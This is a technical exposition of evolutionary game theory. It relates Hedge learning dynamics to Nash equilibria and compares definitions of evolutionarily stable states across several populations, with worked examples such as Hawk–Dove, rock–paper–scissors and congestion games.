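In the strict equilibria, one population consists of hawks and the other of doves. The hawks take the whole resource every time. The doves earn nothing, but they would lose 1 by fighting, because every opponent they meet is a hawk. A single population has no equilibrium of this kind, since its members meet each other. The mixed equilibrium exists in both versions, but it is unstable with two populations.

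Hawk–Dove thus has one Nash equilibrium with one population and three with two. Rock–paper–scissors has one, and the coordination game with three strategies has seven. These numbers are all odd because a game has an odd number of Nash equilibria if all of them are regular, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in their survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. Regularity is a technical condition that excludes borderline cases such as the segment of equilibria with two colours of dove. The number of fixed points can be even, as in rock–paper–scissors, which has four.

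### The growth factor of a rare strategy

Suppose that a few members of population $i$ take up a strategy $k$ that nobody uses at the fixed point $X^*$. From the resulting state $X$, one Hedge update changes their share by the factor

$$\frac{\hat X^i_k}{X^i_k} = \frac{\exp\{\alpha F^i_k(X)\}}{\frac{1}{\omega_i}\sum_{l \in S_i} X^i_l \exp\{\alpha F^i_l(X)\}} .$$

Payoffs are continuous, so near $X^*$ the numerator is close to $\exp\{\alpha F^i_k(X^*)\}$. Almost all the mass in the denominator is on strategies that earn about $c_i$, so the denominator is close to $e^{\alpha c_i}$. As $X$ approaches $X^*$, the growth factor therefore tends to

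$$\exp\bigl\{\alpha\,\bigl(F^i_k(X^*) - c_i\bigr)\bigr\} .$$

A missing strategy's growth factor is above one exactly when that strategy would earn more than the strategies in use. A fixed point is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when no missing strategy has a growth factor above one. The learning rate changes the size of the factor but not whether it is above or below one.

Among doves, rare hawks have an advantage of 1, so under Hedge they grow by a factor of $e^{\alpha}$, or 2.72 at $\alpha = 1$. At the same step size, the factor is 1.5 under the linear update, where it equals $(1 + \alpha F^i_k)/(1 + \alpha c_i)$, and 2 under the straight-step imitation rule. Hedge isn't always the fastest: at $\alpha = 0.5$, rare doves among hawks grow by a factor of 1.65 under Hedge and 2 under the linear update. All three rules agree on whether a rare strategy grows. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos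 found that both pure states of their congestion game, which has the same incentives as Hawk–Dove, repel nearby states under the linear update and the imitation rule at every permitted step size. The same holds for Hedge, because $e^{\alpha} > 1$ for every $\alpha > 0$.

A growth factor above one makes a fixed point unstable. For any $\lambda$ between one and the growth factor, continuity gives a neighbourhood $U$ of $X^*$ in which every update multiplies the share of $k$ by at least $\lambda$. If the share starts at $\varepsilon > 0$ and the orbit (the sequence of states that the updates produce) stays in $U$ for $T$ rounds, the share reaches at least $\lambda^T \varepsilon$. But no share can exceed the population's mass $\omega_i$, so the orbit must eventually leave $U$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

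Ecologists use the same test to check whether an absent species could invade a community. In *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity*, Nassor, Biermé and colleagues (2026) call a fixed point saturated if no absent species could grow there. They use the test to discard many unstable fixed points before calculating how the species already present affect each other, which is harder. For the replicator equation, the saturated fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

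The two calculations can be done separately because, to first order, the next share of a missing strategy depends only on its own present share. In the matrix of derivatives of the update at $X^*$, the row for a missing strategy $k$ has only one nonzero entry, its growth factor on the diagonal, so the growth factor is an eigenvalue. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the corresponding result for the replicator equation, where the eigenvalue is the payoff difference $F^i_k(X^*) - c_i$ itself. The remaining eigenvalues describe movements among the strategies in use and do not depend on the growth factors of missing strategies.

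### Limits and stable states are Nash equilibria

Two theorems relate the behaviour of orbits to Nash equilibria. They hold for any number of populations, any continuous payoffs and any fixed learning rate $\alpha > 0$.

> If an orbit that starts with every strategy present converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.

For the proof, let $L$ be the limit, and let $j$ be a strategy in use at $L$. Suppose another strategy $k$ in the same population earns $d > 0$ more than $j$ at $L$. Once the orbit is close enough to $L$, strategy $k$ earns at least $d/2$ more than $j$ in every round, so each update multiplies the ratio $X^i_k / X^i_j$ by at least $e^{\alpha d/2}$. The ratio starts positive and Hedge keeps it positive, so it grows without bound. That is impossible, because $X^i_k$ is at most $\omega_i$ and $X^i_j$ tends to the positive number $L^i_j$. Hence no strategy earns more at $L$ than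 a strategy in use in the same population, so $L$ is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument needs only that $k$ was present at the start. If some strategies were missing at the start, the limit of a convergent orbit is a Nash equilibrium of the game without those strategies.

The learning rate, however, must not fade too quickly. Suppose Hawk–Dove starts with 25% hawks and the rate halves every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...). These rates add up to 1, and the hawks' advantage is never more than 0.5, so the ratio of hawks to doves grows by less than a factor of $e^{0.5}$ over the infinite run. The orbit converges to a state with less than 35.5% hawks, which isn't even a fixed point. The proof still works for varying rates if their sum is infinite.

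The second theorem is about stability. A fixed point is Lyapunov-stable if, for every neighbourhood $U$ of it, there is a smaller neighbourhood $V$ such that orbits starting in $V$ never leave $U$. The orbits need not converge to the fixed point. For example, when doves can be grey or white and the learning rate is small, a slight change in the mix of colours at 50% hawks neither grows nor disappears.

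> Every Lyapunov-stable fixed point is a Nash equilibrium.

If a fixed point is not a Nash equilibrium, some missing strategy $k$ has a growth factor above one. Every neighbourhood $V$ of the fixed point inside the neighbourhood $U$ from the instability argument contains states where a small share of the population plays $k$, and orbits from those states leave $U$. So the fixed point is not Lyapunov-stable.

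Sandholm credits both results, for continuous-time imitation, to Immanuel Bomze's 1986 classification of games in biology and to Nachbar's *“Evolutionary” Selection Dynamics in Games* (1990), which covers a class of dynamics that includes the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund combine them with two simpler facts, that every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point and that every strict one is asymptotically stable. They report that others call the four statements together the "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory". They state it for the replicator equation but note that it also holds for the linear update.

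Strict equilibria are also asymptotically stable under Hedge, at any learning rate. Each population uses a single strategy in a strict equilibrium, so any deviation must introduce unused strategies, which all have growth factors below one. Both strict equilibria of two-population Hawk–Dove are therefore asymptotically stable.

The first theorem applies only to orbits that converge. Chen and colleagues restate the folk theorem for every limit point of an orbit, meaning every state to which the orbit returns arbitrarily closely again and again. The restated theorem is false. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win has payoff 0.55 and a loss has payoff −1. Under the replicator equation, an orbit that starts away from the centre with all three strategies present spirals outwards and keeps passing near all three corners, so it does not converge. Each corner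 is a limit point of the orbit, but none is a Nash equilibrium.

### Nash equilibria that orbits avoid

The converse of each theorem is false. In the coordination game with payoffs $X_1$, $2X_2$ and $3X_3$, the state $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$ is a Nash equilibrium, because the first two strategies earn 2/3 and the third would earn nothing. The third strategy's growth factor is well below one, but the equilibrium is still unstable because a small shift between the two strategies already in use gets larger. If their shares become 68% and 32%, the first earns 0.68 and the second 0.64. The first then grows, its advantage widens, and the population ends up using only that strategy.

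A tie can make a Nash equilibrium both unstable and unreachable. Suppose that strategy B always earns 1, while strategy A earns 1 against A and nothing against B. If $b$ is the share of B in a single population, the payoffs are

$$F_A = 1 - b, \qquad F_B = 1 .$$

When everyone uses A, both payoffs are 1, so this state is a Nash equilibrium and B has a growth factor of exactly one. When a share $b > 0$ of the population uses B, B earns $b$ more than A, so its share rises every round and approaches 1. An orbit that starts with both strategies therefore never converges to the all-A state. B spreads slowly at first because its payoff advantage is only as large as its share. At $\alpha = 1$, B needs a little over 100 rounds to grow from 1% to half of the population.

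Random models give an idea of how often stability fails. Nassor and colleagues generated 10,000 communities of ten competing species using the Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology, which one can rewrite as a replicator equation with one extra strategy. Every community had at least one saturated state, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium. When about 90% of the possible interactions between species were present, 3.7% of the communities had no stable state. Passing the test against absent species therefore does not guarantee that the species present can reach a stable state.

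### Extinct and rare strategies

The theorem on limits rules out non-Nash fixed points only for orbits that start with every strategy present. Avramopoulos points out that multiplicative rules cannot bring back an extinct strategy. Bringing one back requires a rule that lets agents try strategies nobody around them is using.

A very rare strategy does come back if it has an advantage, but it can take a long time. Suppose that it starts with a share of one in a million and always earns 0.5 more than the other strategies. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each round multiplies the ratio of its share to the rest by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. The number of rounds until it makes up half of the population is

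$$\frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000)}{0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 276 .$$

After 138 of those rounds, it has only reached one in a thousand. Starting a thousand times rarer would add another 138 rounds, and a learning rate of 0.01 would make the process take ten times as long.

Sandholm makes the same point about continuous dynamics, which move slowly near any rest point and so take a long time to leave one that isn't a Nash equilibrium. An observer could easily mistake such a point for a stable outcome. If Hawk–Dove starts with one hawk per million animals and $\alpha = 0.1$, doves make up more than 99% of the population for about the first 90 rounds, and hawks reach 25% by about round 135.

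Strategies can also become this rare during a run, because Hedge responds to total payoffs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, if a strategy earns 0.5 less per round than another for 1,000 rounds, the ratio of its share to the other's falls to about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of its starting value. The strategy must then earn 0.5 more per round for another 1,000 rounds to restore that ratio.

In a real population, no positive share can be smaller than one individual, so among a million animals a share of $10^{-22}$ means the strategy is gone. Even a strategy with an advantage can disappear by chance while only a few individuals use it, and if agents only imitate each other, it cannot return because nobody is left to copy.

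Computers also have a smallest positive number, about $5 \times 10^{-324}$ in the usual double-precision format, and they round results much below it to zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the share of a strategy that earns 1 less than the others in every round rounds to zero within 750 rounds. In a two-strategy game, this happens within 40 rounds if the program stores only the common strategy's share and computes the rare one as the remainder, because the common strategy's share rounds to 1. If the lost strategy would later have become the best one, the simulation can settle at a non-Nash fixed point that the theorem rules out for exact arithmetic. To avoid this, a program can store each strategy's total payoff instead of its share and compute the shares from the totals in every round. A share may still round to zero for a while, but it becomes positive again once the strategy's total is close enough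 to the others.

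## What is an evolutionarily stable state when there are several populations?

At a Nash equilibrium, a single negligible agent cannot gain by switching strategies. Maynard Smith and Price introduced evolutionary stability by considering a small group of mutants that has already entered the population, so that mutants also meet each other. By Maynard Smith's definition, which Cressman and Apaloo (2016) quote in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, natural selection keeps any mutant strategy from spreading. Three ways of making this precise are equivalent for one population with linear payoffs, but their natural generalizations to several populations are not.

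### Resistance to rare mutants

Take a single population of mass 1 with payoffs $F(X) = AX$, in which everyone plays the mixed strategy $X^*$. Now let a share $\varepsilon$ of the population play $Y$ instead, so that the average strategy becomes $P = (1-\varepsilon)X^* + \varepsilon Y$. The incumbents then earn more than the mutants by

$$(X^* - Y)\cdot AP \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\,(X^* - Y)\cdot AX^* \;+\; \varepsilon\,(X^* - Y)\cdot AY .$$

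The first term comes from meetings with incumbents and the second from the much rarer meetings with mutants. The strategy $X^*$ is evolutionarily stable if it satisfies any of these conditions:

1. Invasion barrier: for every $Y \ne X^*$ there is a number $b > 0$ such that the incumbents earn more than the mutants whenever $0 < \varepsilon < b$.
2. Two-part condition: $(X^* - Y)\cdot AX^* \ge 0$ for every $Y$, and if this is an equality for some $Y \ne X^*$, then $(X^* - Y)\cdot AY > 0$.
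3. Local superiority: $(X^* - X)\cdot AX > 0$ for every $X \ne X^*$ in some neighbourhood of $X^*$.

Maynard Smith and Price used the two-part condition. Avramopoulos credits local superiority to Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979).

The invasion barrier and the two-part condition are equivalent because, for small $\varepsilon$, the first term in the formula for the incumbents' advantage determines the advantage's sign unless that term is zero, in which case the second term does. Local superiority implies an invasion barrier because $P$ is close to $X^*$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, and $X^* - P = \varepsilon(X^* - Y)$, so $(X^* - P)\cdot AP$ is $\varepsilon$ times the incumbents' advantage.

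To get from barriers to local superiority, we still need one barrier that works in all directions. Every state near $X^*$ is a mixture of $X^*$ with a small share of some $Y$ that lacks at least one strategy used at $X^*$. The set of such $Y$ is closed and bounded, and with linear payoffs the barrier varies continuously over it, so the barriers have a positive minimum.

In the coordination game with payoffs $X_1$, $2X_2$ and $3X_3$, for example, suppose everyone plays the first strategy and a share $\varepsilon$ then switches to the third. The incumbents earn $1 - \varepsilon$ and the mutants earn $3\varepsilon$, so the barrier is 1/4. Against mutants who play the second strategy it is 1/3, and no mixture of strategies has a barrier below 1/4. The pure state is therefore evolutionarily stable, although a group of more than a quarter of the population could overturn it.

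### Strategies and states

Maynard Smith and Price's evolutionarily stable strategy is one that all members of a population play, and it may be mixed. Taylor and Jonker applied the same conditions to the shares of pure strategies in a population, which gives an evolutionarily stable state. Both are abbreviated ESS, which here means the state. In a single population with random pairing, the conditions are identical because payoffs depend only on the average behaviour. With several populations, the two interpretations lead to different definitions.

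Local superiority is the easiest condition to generalize, since it doesn't mention mutants or a payoff matrix. In a population game with any number of populations, $X^*$ is an ESS if it has a neighbourhood $O$ such that

$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) > 0 \quad \text{for all } X \in O,\ X \ne X^* .$$

The dot product again sums over all strategies and populations. If the populations are at $X$, a tiny group distributed like $X^*$ would earn more in total than a group of the same size distributed like $X$. When the inequality holds on the whole state space, $X^*$ is a global ESS.

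With nonlinear payoffs, the barriers for different mutant strategies may come arbitrarily close to zero, so a separate barrier for each strategy is not enough. In *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sandholm (2009) shows that in one population the general definition is equivalent to a uniform invasion barrier, a single positive number that is a barrier against every $Y$.

### Every ESS is an isolated Nash equilibrium

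The set of evolutionarily stable states fits inside the sets from the previous sections:

$$\text{ESSs} \;\subseteq\; \text{isolated Nash equilibria} \;\subseteq\; \text{Nash equilibria} \;\subseteq\; \text{fixed points} .$$

To prove the first inclusion, let $X^*$ be an ESS with neighbourhood $O$, and let $Y$ be any other state. For small $\varepsilon > 0$, the state $X_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)X^* + \varepsilon Y$ lies in $O$, so

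$$0 < (X^* - X_\varepsilon)\cdot F(X_\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,(X^* - Y)\cdot F(X_\varepsilon) .$$

Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon \to 0$ gives $(X^* - Y)\cdot F(X^*) \ge 0$, since $F$ is continuous. This is the variational inequality for Nash equilibrium. Suppose $O$ contained a second Nash equilibrium $Z$. Then $(Z - X^*)\cdot F(Z) \ge 0$, but the definition of an ESS gives $(X^* - Z)\cdot F(Z) > 0$, a contradiction. So $X^*$ is the only Nash equilibrium in $O$.

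The last inclusion is already familiar. It is strict because of states such as all doves.

Splitting the dove strategy into two identical strategies, grey and white, does not change how often animals fight. But the Nash equilibria then form a segment, so none of them is isolated and the game has no ESS.

An isolated Nash equilibrium need not be an ESS either. In the coordination game, the mixture $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$ fails because a group that plays only the first strategy ties with the incumbents at first and does better than they do once its members meet each other. Rock–paper–scissors is a closer call. Let a win pay $w$, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let $X^*$ be the centre, the only Nash equilibrium. Then

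$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = (w - 1)\left(\tfrac13 - rp - ps - sr\right) .$$

The second factor is positive everywhere except at the centre. The centre is therefore a global ESS if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, and not an ESS otherwise. In the standard game, where $w = 1$, the expression is zero at every state.

A strict equilibrium is always an ESS, with any number of populations. If each population $i$ uses only strategy $j_i$, then

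$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = \sum_i \sum_{k \ne j_i} X^i_k\,\bigl(F^i_{j_i}(X) - F^i_k(X)\bigr) .$$

Near $X^*$ all the payoff differences are positive, and unless $X = X^*$ at least one of the shares $X^i_k$ is positive too.

In one population, a pure ESS need not be strict. Suppose that strategy C always earns 1, while strategy D earns 1 against C and nothing against D. If everyone plays C, a D player would do equally well. But once a share $d$ of the population plays D, those players earn only $1 - d$, and $(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = d^2$, so the all-C state is an ESS. Sandholm (2010) uses this game in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* as an example of an ESS that is not regular. At a regular ESS, a concept from Taylor and Jonker, every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use, and

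$$z \cdot DF(X^*)\,z < 0$$

for every nonzero shift $z$ of mass among the strategies in use within each population. Here $DF$ is the matrix of the payoffs' derivatives, which is simply $A$ in a linear game.

### Populations that do not affect their own payoffs

In 1980 Reinhard Selten found that mixed ESSs disappear when animals meet only opponents in a different role, such as owners of a territory meeting intruders. In terms of population games:

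> If the payoffs of population $i$ do not depend on its own state $X^i$, then at any ESS, population $i$ uses a single strategy, and all its other strategies earn strictly less.

For the proof, suppose that at an ESS $X^*$ some other distribution $Y^i$ of population $i$ would earn as much in total as $X^{*i}$. Move population $i$ a small step $\varepsilon$ towards $Y^i$ and leave all other populations where they are. At the resulting state $X$ only population $i$ contributes to the sum, so

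$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = \varepsilon\,(X^{*i} - Y^i)\cdot F^i(X) = \varepsilon\,(X^{*i} - Y^i)\cdot F^i(X^*) = 0 .$$

The second equality holds because population $i$'s payoffs don't depend on its own state and no other population has moved. An ESS requires this value to be positive, however small the step, so $X^{*i}$ must be the only best reply to $X^*$. A mixed distribution is never the only best reply, since moving all the mass to one of the strategies in use would earn the same payoff.

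If no population affects its own payoffs, the ESSs are exactly the strict equilibria. This condition holds in every game among finitely many players who use mixed strategies, because no player plays against themselves.

Hawk–Dove shows the difference. In one population with a share $h$ of hawks, hawks earn $1 - 2h$ more than doves. At the even split,

$$(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) = \left(\tfrac12 - h\right)(1 - 2h) = 2\left(\tfrac12 - h\right)^2 ,$$

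which is positive for every $h \ne 1/2$, so the even split is a global ESS. When the members of two populations meet only each other, let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which the two shares of hawks fall short of one half. Hawks in population 1 now earn $2v$ more than doves, and hawks in population 2 earn $2u$ more. The sum is

$$u \cdot 2v + v \cdot 2u = 4uv .$$

It is positive if both populations have too few hawks or both have too many, zero if only one population deviates, and negative if they deviate in opposite directions. For example, it is −0.04 with 60% hawks in population 1 and 40% in population 2. The negative case does not show up in the single-population model, which has only one share of hawks and so assumes $u = v$. The two strict equilibria, with hawks in one population and doves in the other, are the only ESSs of the two-population game.

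Intermediate cases are possible too. If a fraction $\lambda$ of each animal's contests is with members of its own population and the rest are with the other one, the sum becomes

$$(u + v)^2 + (2\lambda - 1)(u - v)^2 .$$

The even split is then an ESS exactly when $\lambda > 1/2$, meaning that animals meet their own population more often than the other. A mixed ESS requires a population to have some influence on its own payoffs, but that influence may be too weak to produce one.

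### Why traffic can have a mixed ESS

Selten's result does not apply to drivers from the same town, because they slow one another down. In models where payoffs depend directly on aggregate behaviour, Sandholm considers it exceptional for a population to have no effect on its own payoffs. When members of different populations meet in random pairs, however, a population never affects its own payoffs.

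Suppose that two towns, each with a mass 1 of drivers, share a bridge, and that each town also has a private road. The delay on the bridge and on each road equals the amount of traffic there. If $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of traffic that the towns send over the bridge, the delays for the first town are $x + y$ on the bridge and $1 - x$ on its road. Equal delays for both towns require $x = y = 1/3$. With $u = 1/3 - x$ and $v = 1/3 - y$, the bridge is better than the private road by $2u + v$ for the first town and by $u + 2v$ for the second, so the sum is

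$$u(2u + v) + v(u + 2v) = u^2 + v^2 + (u + v)^2 .$$

This is positive unless both towns are at 1/3. The equilibrium is a global ESS in which both populations are mixed. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call the underlying mechanism "self-defeating externalities": when agents switch, the strategies they abandon improve relative to the ones they adopt.

But congestion alone does not guarantee an ESS. Suppose instead that drivers from both towns can use either of two roads. Any state with equal total traffic on the two roads is a Nash equilibrium, whichever town the drivers come from. These equilibria form a segment, so none is an ESS. Avramopoulos notes that equilibria of congestion games are global ESSs under mild assumptions, which must exclude cases like this one.

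### Competing definitions

The definition with the sum goes back to Peter Taylor in 1979, and Sandholm calls it Taylor ESS. To compare it with the alternatives, write

$$G_i(X) = (X^{*i} - X^i)\cdot F^i(X)$$

for the contribution of population $i$. A Taylor ESS requires $\sum_i G_i(X) > 0$ at every nearby state $X \ne X^*$. Ross Cressman's weaker definition requires only that $G_i(X) > 0$ for at least one population, which may be a different one at each $X$. Cressman, Garay and Hofbauer (2001), in *Evolutionary Stability Concepts for N-Species Frequency-Dependent Interactions*, study this concept for any number of species under the name N-species ESS.

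Every Taylor ESS is a Cressman ESS, since a positive sum has a positive term. The mixed equilibrium of two-population Hawk–Dove is still not an ESS under the weaker definition. The proof of Selten's result changes the state of only one population, so all other terms are zero and the remaining term would have to be positive.

The definitions do differ when populations affect their own payoffs. Suppose that each of two populations has strategies A and B, and let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which the shares of A fall short of one half. Strategy A earns $u$ more than B in population 1 and $v + 1.5u$ more in population 2. At the even split,

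$$G_1 + G_2 = u^2 + 1.5\,uv + v^2 ,$$

which is positive unless $u = v = 0$. Now double all payoffs in population 2. The sum becomes

$$u^2 + 3uv + 2v^2 = (u + v)(u + 2v) ,$$

which is negative at $u = 0.03$ and $v = -0.02$, for instance. The state is no longer a Taylor ESS. It is still a Cressman ESS, because doubling payoffs does not change the sign of any $G_i$.

This is awkward because the sum compares payoffs between populations, and the reproductive success of a bee and a flower may have no common unit. The example also shows that a state can be stable without being a Taylor ESS. Under the replicator equation, population 1 returns to its even split whatever population 2 does, and population 2 then returns too, with or without the doubling.

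A third definition requires every $G_i$ to be positive, but only at states where all populations deviate at once. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other two. This third definition admits some pure equilibria with ties. For example, suppose two populations play the game with strategies C and D against each other, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their shares of D players. For the all-C state, $G_1 = G_2 = d_1 d_2$, which is positive if both populations deviate. If only population 1 deviates, it does not move back toward all-C, because its D players meet only C players and earn as much as its C players do. Dubey and colleagues point out that such a state is at best Lyapunov-stable.

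They also trace a disagreement about mixed equilibria to the same detail. If only joint deviations count, the weaker "at least one" condition allows some mixed equilibria even when populations don't affect their own payoffs. An example is matching pennies, in which population 1 wins if two coins match and population 2 wins if they differ. With stakes of 1, the even split has $G_1 = -4uv$ and $G_2 = 4uv$, so one is positive whenever both populations deviate. Hofbauer and Sigmund call such an equilibrium a Nash–Pareto pair. Cressman's definition also covers deviations by a single population, so it excludes the even split.

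| Equilibrium with two populations | Every $G_i > 0$ (joint deviations only) | Sum positive (Taylor) | At least one $G_i > 0$ (Cressman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk–Dove, hawks against doves | yes | yes | yes |
| Hawk–Dove, even split | no | no | no |
| Matching pennies, even split | no | no | no |
| C and D, everyone plays C | yes | no | no |
| Two towns and a bridge | no | yes | yes |
| A and B, doubled payoffs | no | no | yes |

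The choice between Taylor's and Cressman's definitions depends on how the members of a population play. Cressman's fits populations in which everyone plays the same mixed strategy until mutants arrive. If the mutants in each population $i$ all play one alternative $Y^i$, the only variable in each population is the mutants' share. Sandholm reports that the incumbents' strategies form a Cressman ESS exactly when, for every choice of alternatives, mutants that start with small shares die out under the replicator equation.

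When members play pure strategies, as in the population model of Hedge, a population with many strategies can deviate in many directions over time, so one number per population no longer describes the deviation. Cressman and colleagues found that their N-species ESS does not guarantee stability in this setting. Taylor's condition does guarantee it under the replicator equation, so Sandholm prefers that condition for populations of pure strategists. Here, "ESS" without a name means Taylor ESS.

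## Does Hedge converge to an evolutionarily stable state?

Under the replicator equation, every orbit that starts close enough to an ESS converges to it. Hedge moves in steps and can overshoot, so whether it converges depends on the learning rate. If payoffs are linear in the state, Hedge converges from nearby states at every sufficiently small constant rate. With nonlinear payoffs, some ESSs repel nearby states at every constant rate, and Hedge reaches them only if the rate shrinks over time.

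### Relative entropy in continuous time

The proofs track the distance between the current state $X$ and the ESS $X^*$ by their relative entropy:

$$RE(X^*, X) = \sum_i \sum_{j \in S_i} X^{*i}_j \,\ln \frac{X^{*i}_j}{X^i_j} .$$

Strategies that $X^*$ does not use contribute zero to the sum. The sum is zero when $X = X^*$ and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $X$ lacks a strategy that $X^*$ uses, which makes sense because Hedge can never bring that strategy back.

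Along the replicator equation, $\ln X^i_j$ grows at the rate $F^i_j(X) - \bar F^i(X)$. The relative entropy therefore changes at the rate

$$-\sum_i \sum_{j \in S_i} X^{*i}_j \bigl(F^i_j(X) - \bar F^i(X)\bigr) = -(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) .$$

The right-hand side is negative at every state near $X^*$ exactly when $X^*$ is an ESS. A quantity that decreases along every nearby orbit and reaches its minimum only at $X^*$ is a strict Lyapunov function, and its existence proves that $X^*$ is asymptotically stable.

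Taylor and Jonker had proved stability only for regular ESSs. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, removed that restriction. Their proof uses the product of all $X_j^{X^*_j}$, whose logarithm is a constant minus the relative entropy. Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, found a proof independently and also showed that, in a single population with linear payoffs, an ESS that uses every strategy attracts every orbit that starts with every strategy present. This holds because $(X^* - X)\cdot F(X)$ is in this case a quadratic function of $X - X^*$, so its sign depends only on the direction of the deviation.

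### The cost of a discrete step

For Hedge, the logarithm of the update is

$$\ln \hat X^i_j - \ln X^i_j = \alpha F^i_j(X) - \ln Z_i ,$$

where $Z_i$ is the average of the factors $e^{\alpha F^i_k(X)}$ over the members of population $i$.

Multiplying by $-X^{*i}_j$ and summing gives the exact change in relative entropy:

$$RE(X^*, \hat X) - RE(X^*, X) = -\alpha\,(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) + \sum_i \omega_i \bigl(\ln Z_i - \alpha \bar F^i(X)\bigr) .$$

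The first term is the continuous-time gain over time $\alpha$. The last sum is the loss from moving in a discrete step. It equals $RE(X, \hat X)$, the relative entropy between the old state and the new one, so it is positive unless $X$ is a fixed point.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability theory, limits this cost. Let $R_i$ be the payoff spread in population $i$, meaning the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs of the strategies in use. The lemma gives $\ln Z_i - \alpha \bar F^i \le \alpha^2 R_i^2/8$, and therefore

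$$RE(X^*, \hat X) - RE(X^*, X) \;\le\; -\alpha\,(X^* - X)\cdot F(X) + \frac{\alpha^2}{8} \sum_i \omega_i R_i^2 .$$

The gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the bound on the cost to $\alpha^2$. Relative entropy is sure to fall if

$$\alpha < \frac{8\,(X^* - X)\cdot F(X)}{\sum_i \omega_i R_i^2} .$$

In single-population Hawk–Dove with 25% hawks and $\alpha = 1$, relative entropy falls from 0.144 to 0.044 in one round. The gain lowers it by 0.125, and the error from the finite step size raises it by 0.025, slightly less than the bound of 0.031.

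At any share $h$ of hawks, the numerator of the condition is $8 \times 2(\tfrac12 - h)^2$ and the payoff spread is $2\,|\tfrac12 - h|$. The condition is therefore $\alpha < 4$ at every state, so at any constant rate below 4, Hedge converges to the even split from any starting population that contains both hawks and doves.

That limit is exact, because near the even split each update multiplies the deviation by $1 - \alpha/2$, which lies between −1 and 1 only for $\alpha < 4$. With $\alpha = 5$, the population eventually alternates between about 14% and 86% hawks. In congestion games, still larger rates can produce chaos.

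### Avramopoulos's theorem

Avramopoulos proved a discrete-time result for the linear update, rather than Hedge, in the 2016 paper on evolutionary stability. For every ESS of a population game with continuous payoffs, some rule for choosing the learning rate at each state makes the ESS asymptotically stable.

The proof first rescales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. For one population of mass 1, it then goes as follows:

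1. Let $G_j = (1 + \alpha F_j)/(1 + \alpha \bar F)$ be the growth factor of strategy $j$. Since $\ln y \le y - 1$, relative entropy changes by at most $\sum_j X^*_j / G_j - 1$.
2. The ESS condition says nothing directly about these reciprocals. It does say that the average growth factor, weighted by $X^*$, is above one: $\sum_j X^*_j G_j = (1 + \alpha X^* \cdot F)/(1 + \alpha X \cdot F) > 1$.
3. The Kantorovich inequality links the two averages. For positive numbers between $a$ and $b$, the average times the average reciprocal is at most $(a+b)^2/(4ab)$.

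Together, these steps bound the change in relative entropy by

$$\frac{(G_{\min} + G_{\max})^2}{4\,G_{\min} G_{\max}} \cdot \frac{1 + \alpha X \cdot F(X)}{1 + \alpha X^* \cdot F(X)} \;-\; 1 .$$

The first fraction exceeds 1 by an amount of order $\alpha^2$. The second is less than 1 by roughly $\alpha\,(X^* - X)\cdot F(X)$. For small enough $\alpha$, their product is below 1, so relative entropy decreases.

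With linear payoffs, Avramopoulos turns this into an explicit rule, which one can rewrite as

$$\alpha + \alpha^2 < \frac{4\,(X^* - X)\cdot F(X)}{D^2} ,$$

where $D$ is the payoff spread. To use it, one has to know $X^*$. Avramopoulos considers that reasonable in some applications, such as internet routing, where engineers can compute the equilibrium in advance but can only adjust the parameters of the users' algorithms.

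To remove this requirement, the paper replaces the unknown $X^*$ with the next state $\hat X$. Two lemmas motivate the substitution. The next state always earns more against $X$ than $X$ does, and near an ESS with small $\alpha$, the ESS earns more still. The proposed rule starts with some learning rate, computes

$$\frac{(G_{\min} + G_{\max})^2}{4\,G_{\min} G_{\max}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,(\hat X - X)\cdot F(X)} ,$$

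and halves the rate until this number is below 1.

Unfortunately, it never is, at least in a single population. The improvement $(\hat X - X)\cdot F(X)$ is itself proportional to $\alpha$, because a smaller step gains less. The paper's expansion treats it as if it stayed fixed while $\alpha$ shrinks. If $V$ is the variance of payoffs across the population, the first factor exceeds 1 by

$$\frac{\alpha^2 D^2}{4\,(1+\alpha F_{\min})(1 + \alpha F_{\max})} , \quad\text{while the denominator of the second exceeds 1 by}\quad \frac{\alpha^2 V}{(1+\alpha)(1+\alpha \bar F)} .$$

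A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and payoffs are below 1, so the first excess is always the larger. The test therefore fails at every learning rate, and the halving never stops.

The theorem still holds, since it only requires some rule to exist and the version that uses $X^*$ works. A fixed schedule of shrinking rates, described below, is a simpler rule that also works and doesn't use $X^*$.

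### When a constant rate is enough

Avramopoulos left open whether a small constant rate would work, but argued that the explicit rule allows only rates that tend to zero as $X$ approaches $X^*$. This is too pessimistic when every strategy is in use at the ESS. The numerator $(X^* - X)\cdot F(X)$ and $D^2$ then both shrink like the squared distance to $X^*$, so their ratio stays above a positive constant. In Hawk–Dove, for example, the ratio equals 1/2 at every state except the even split.

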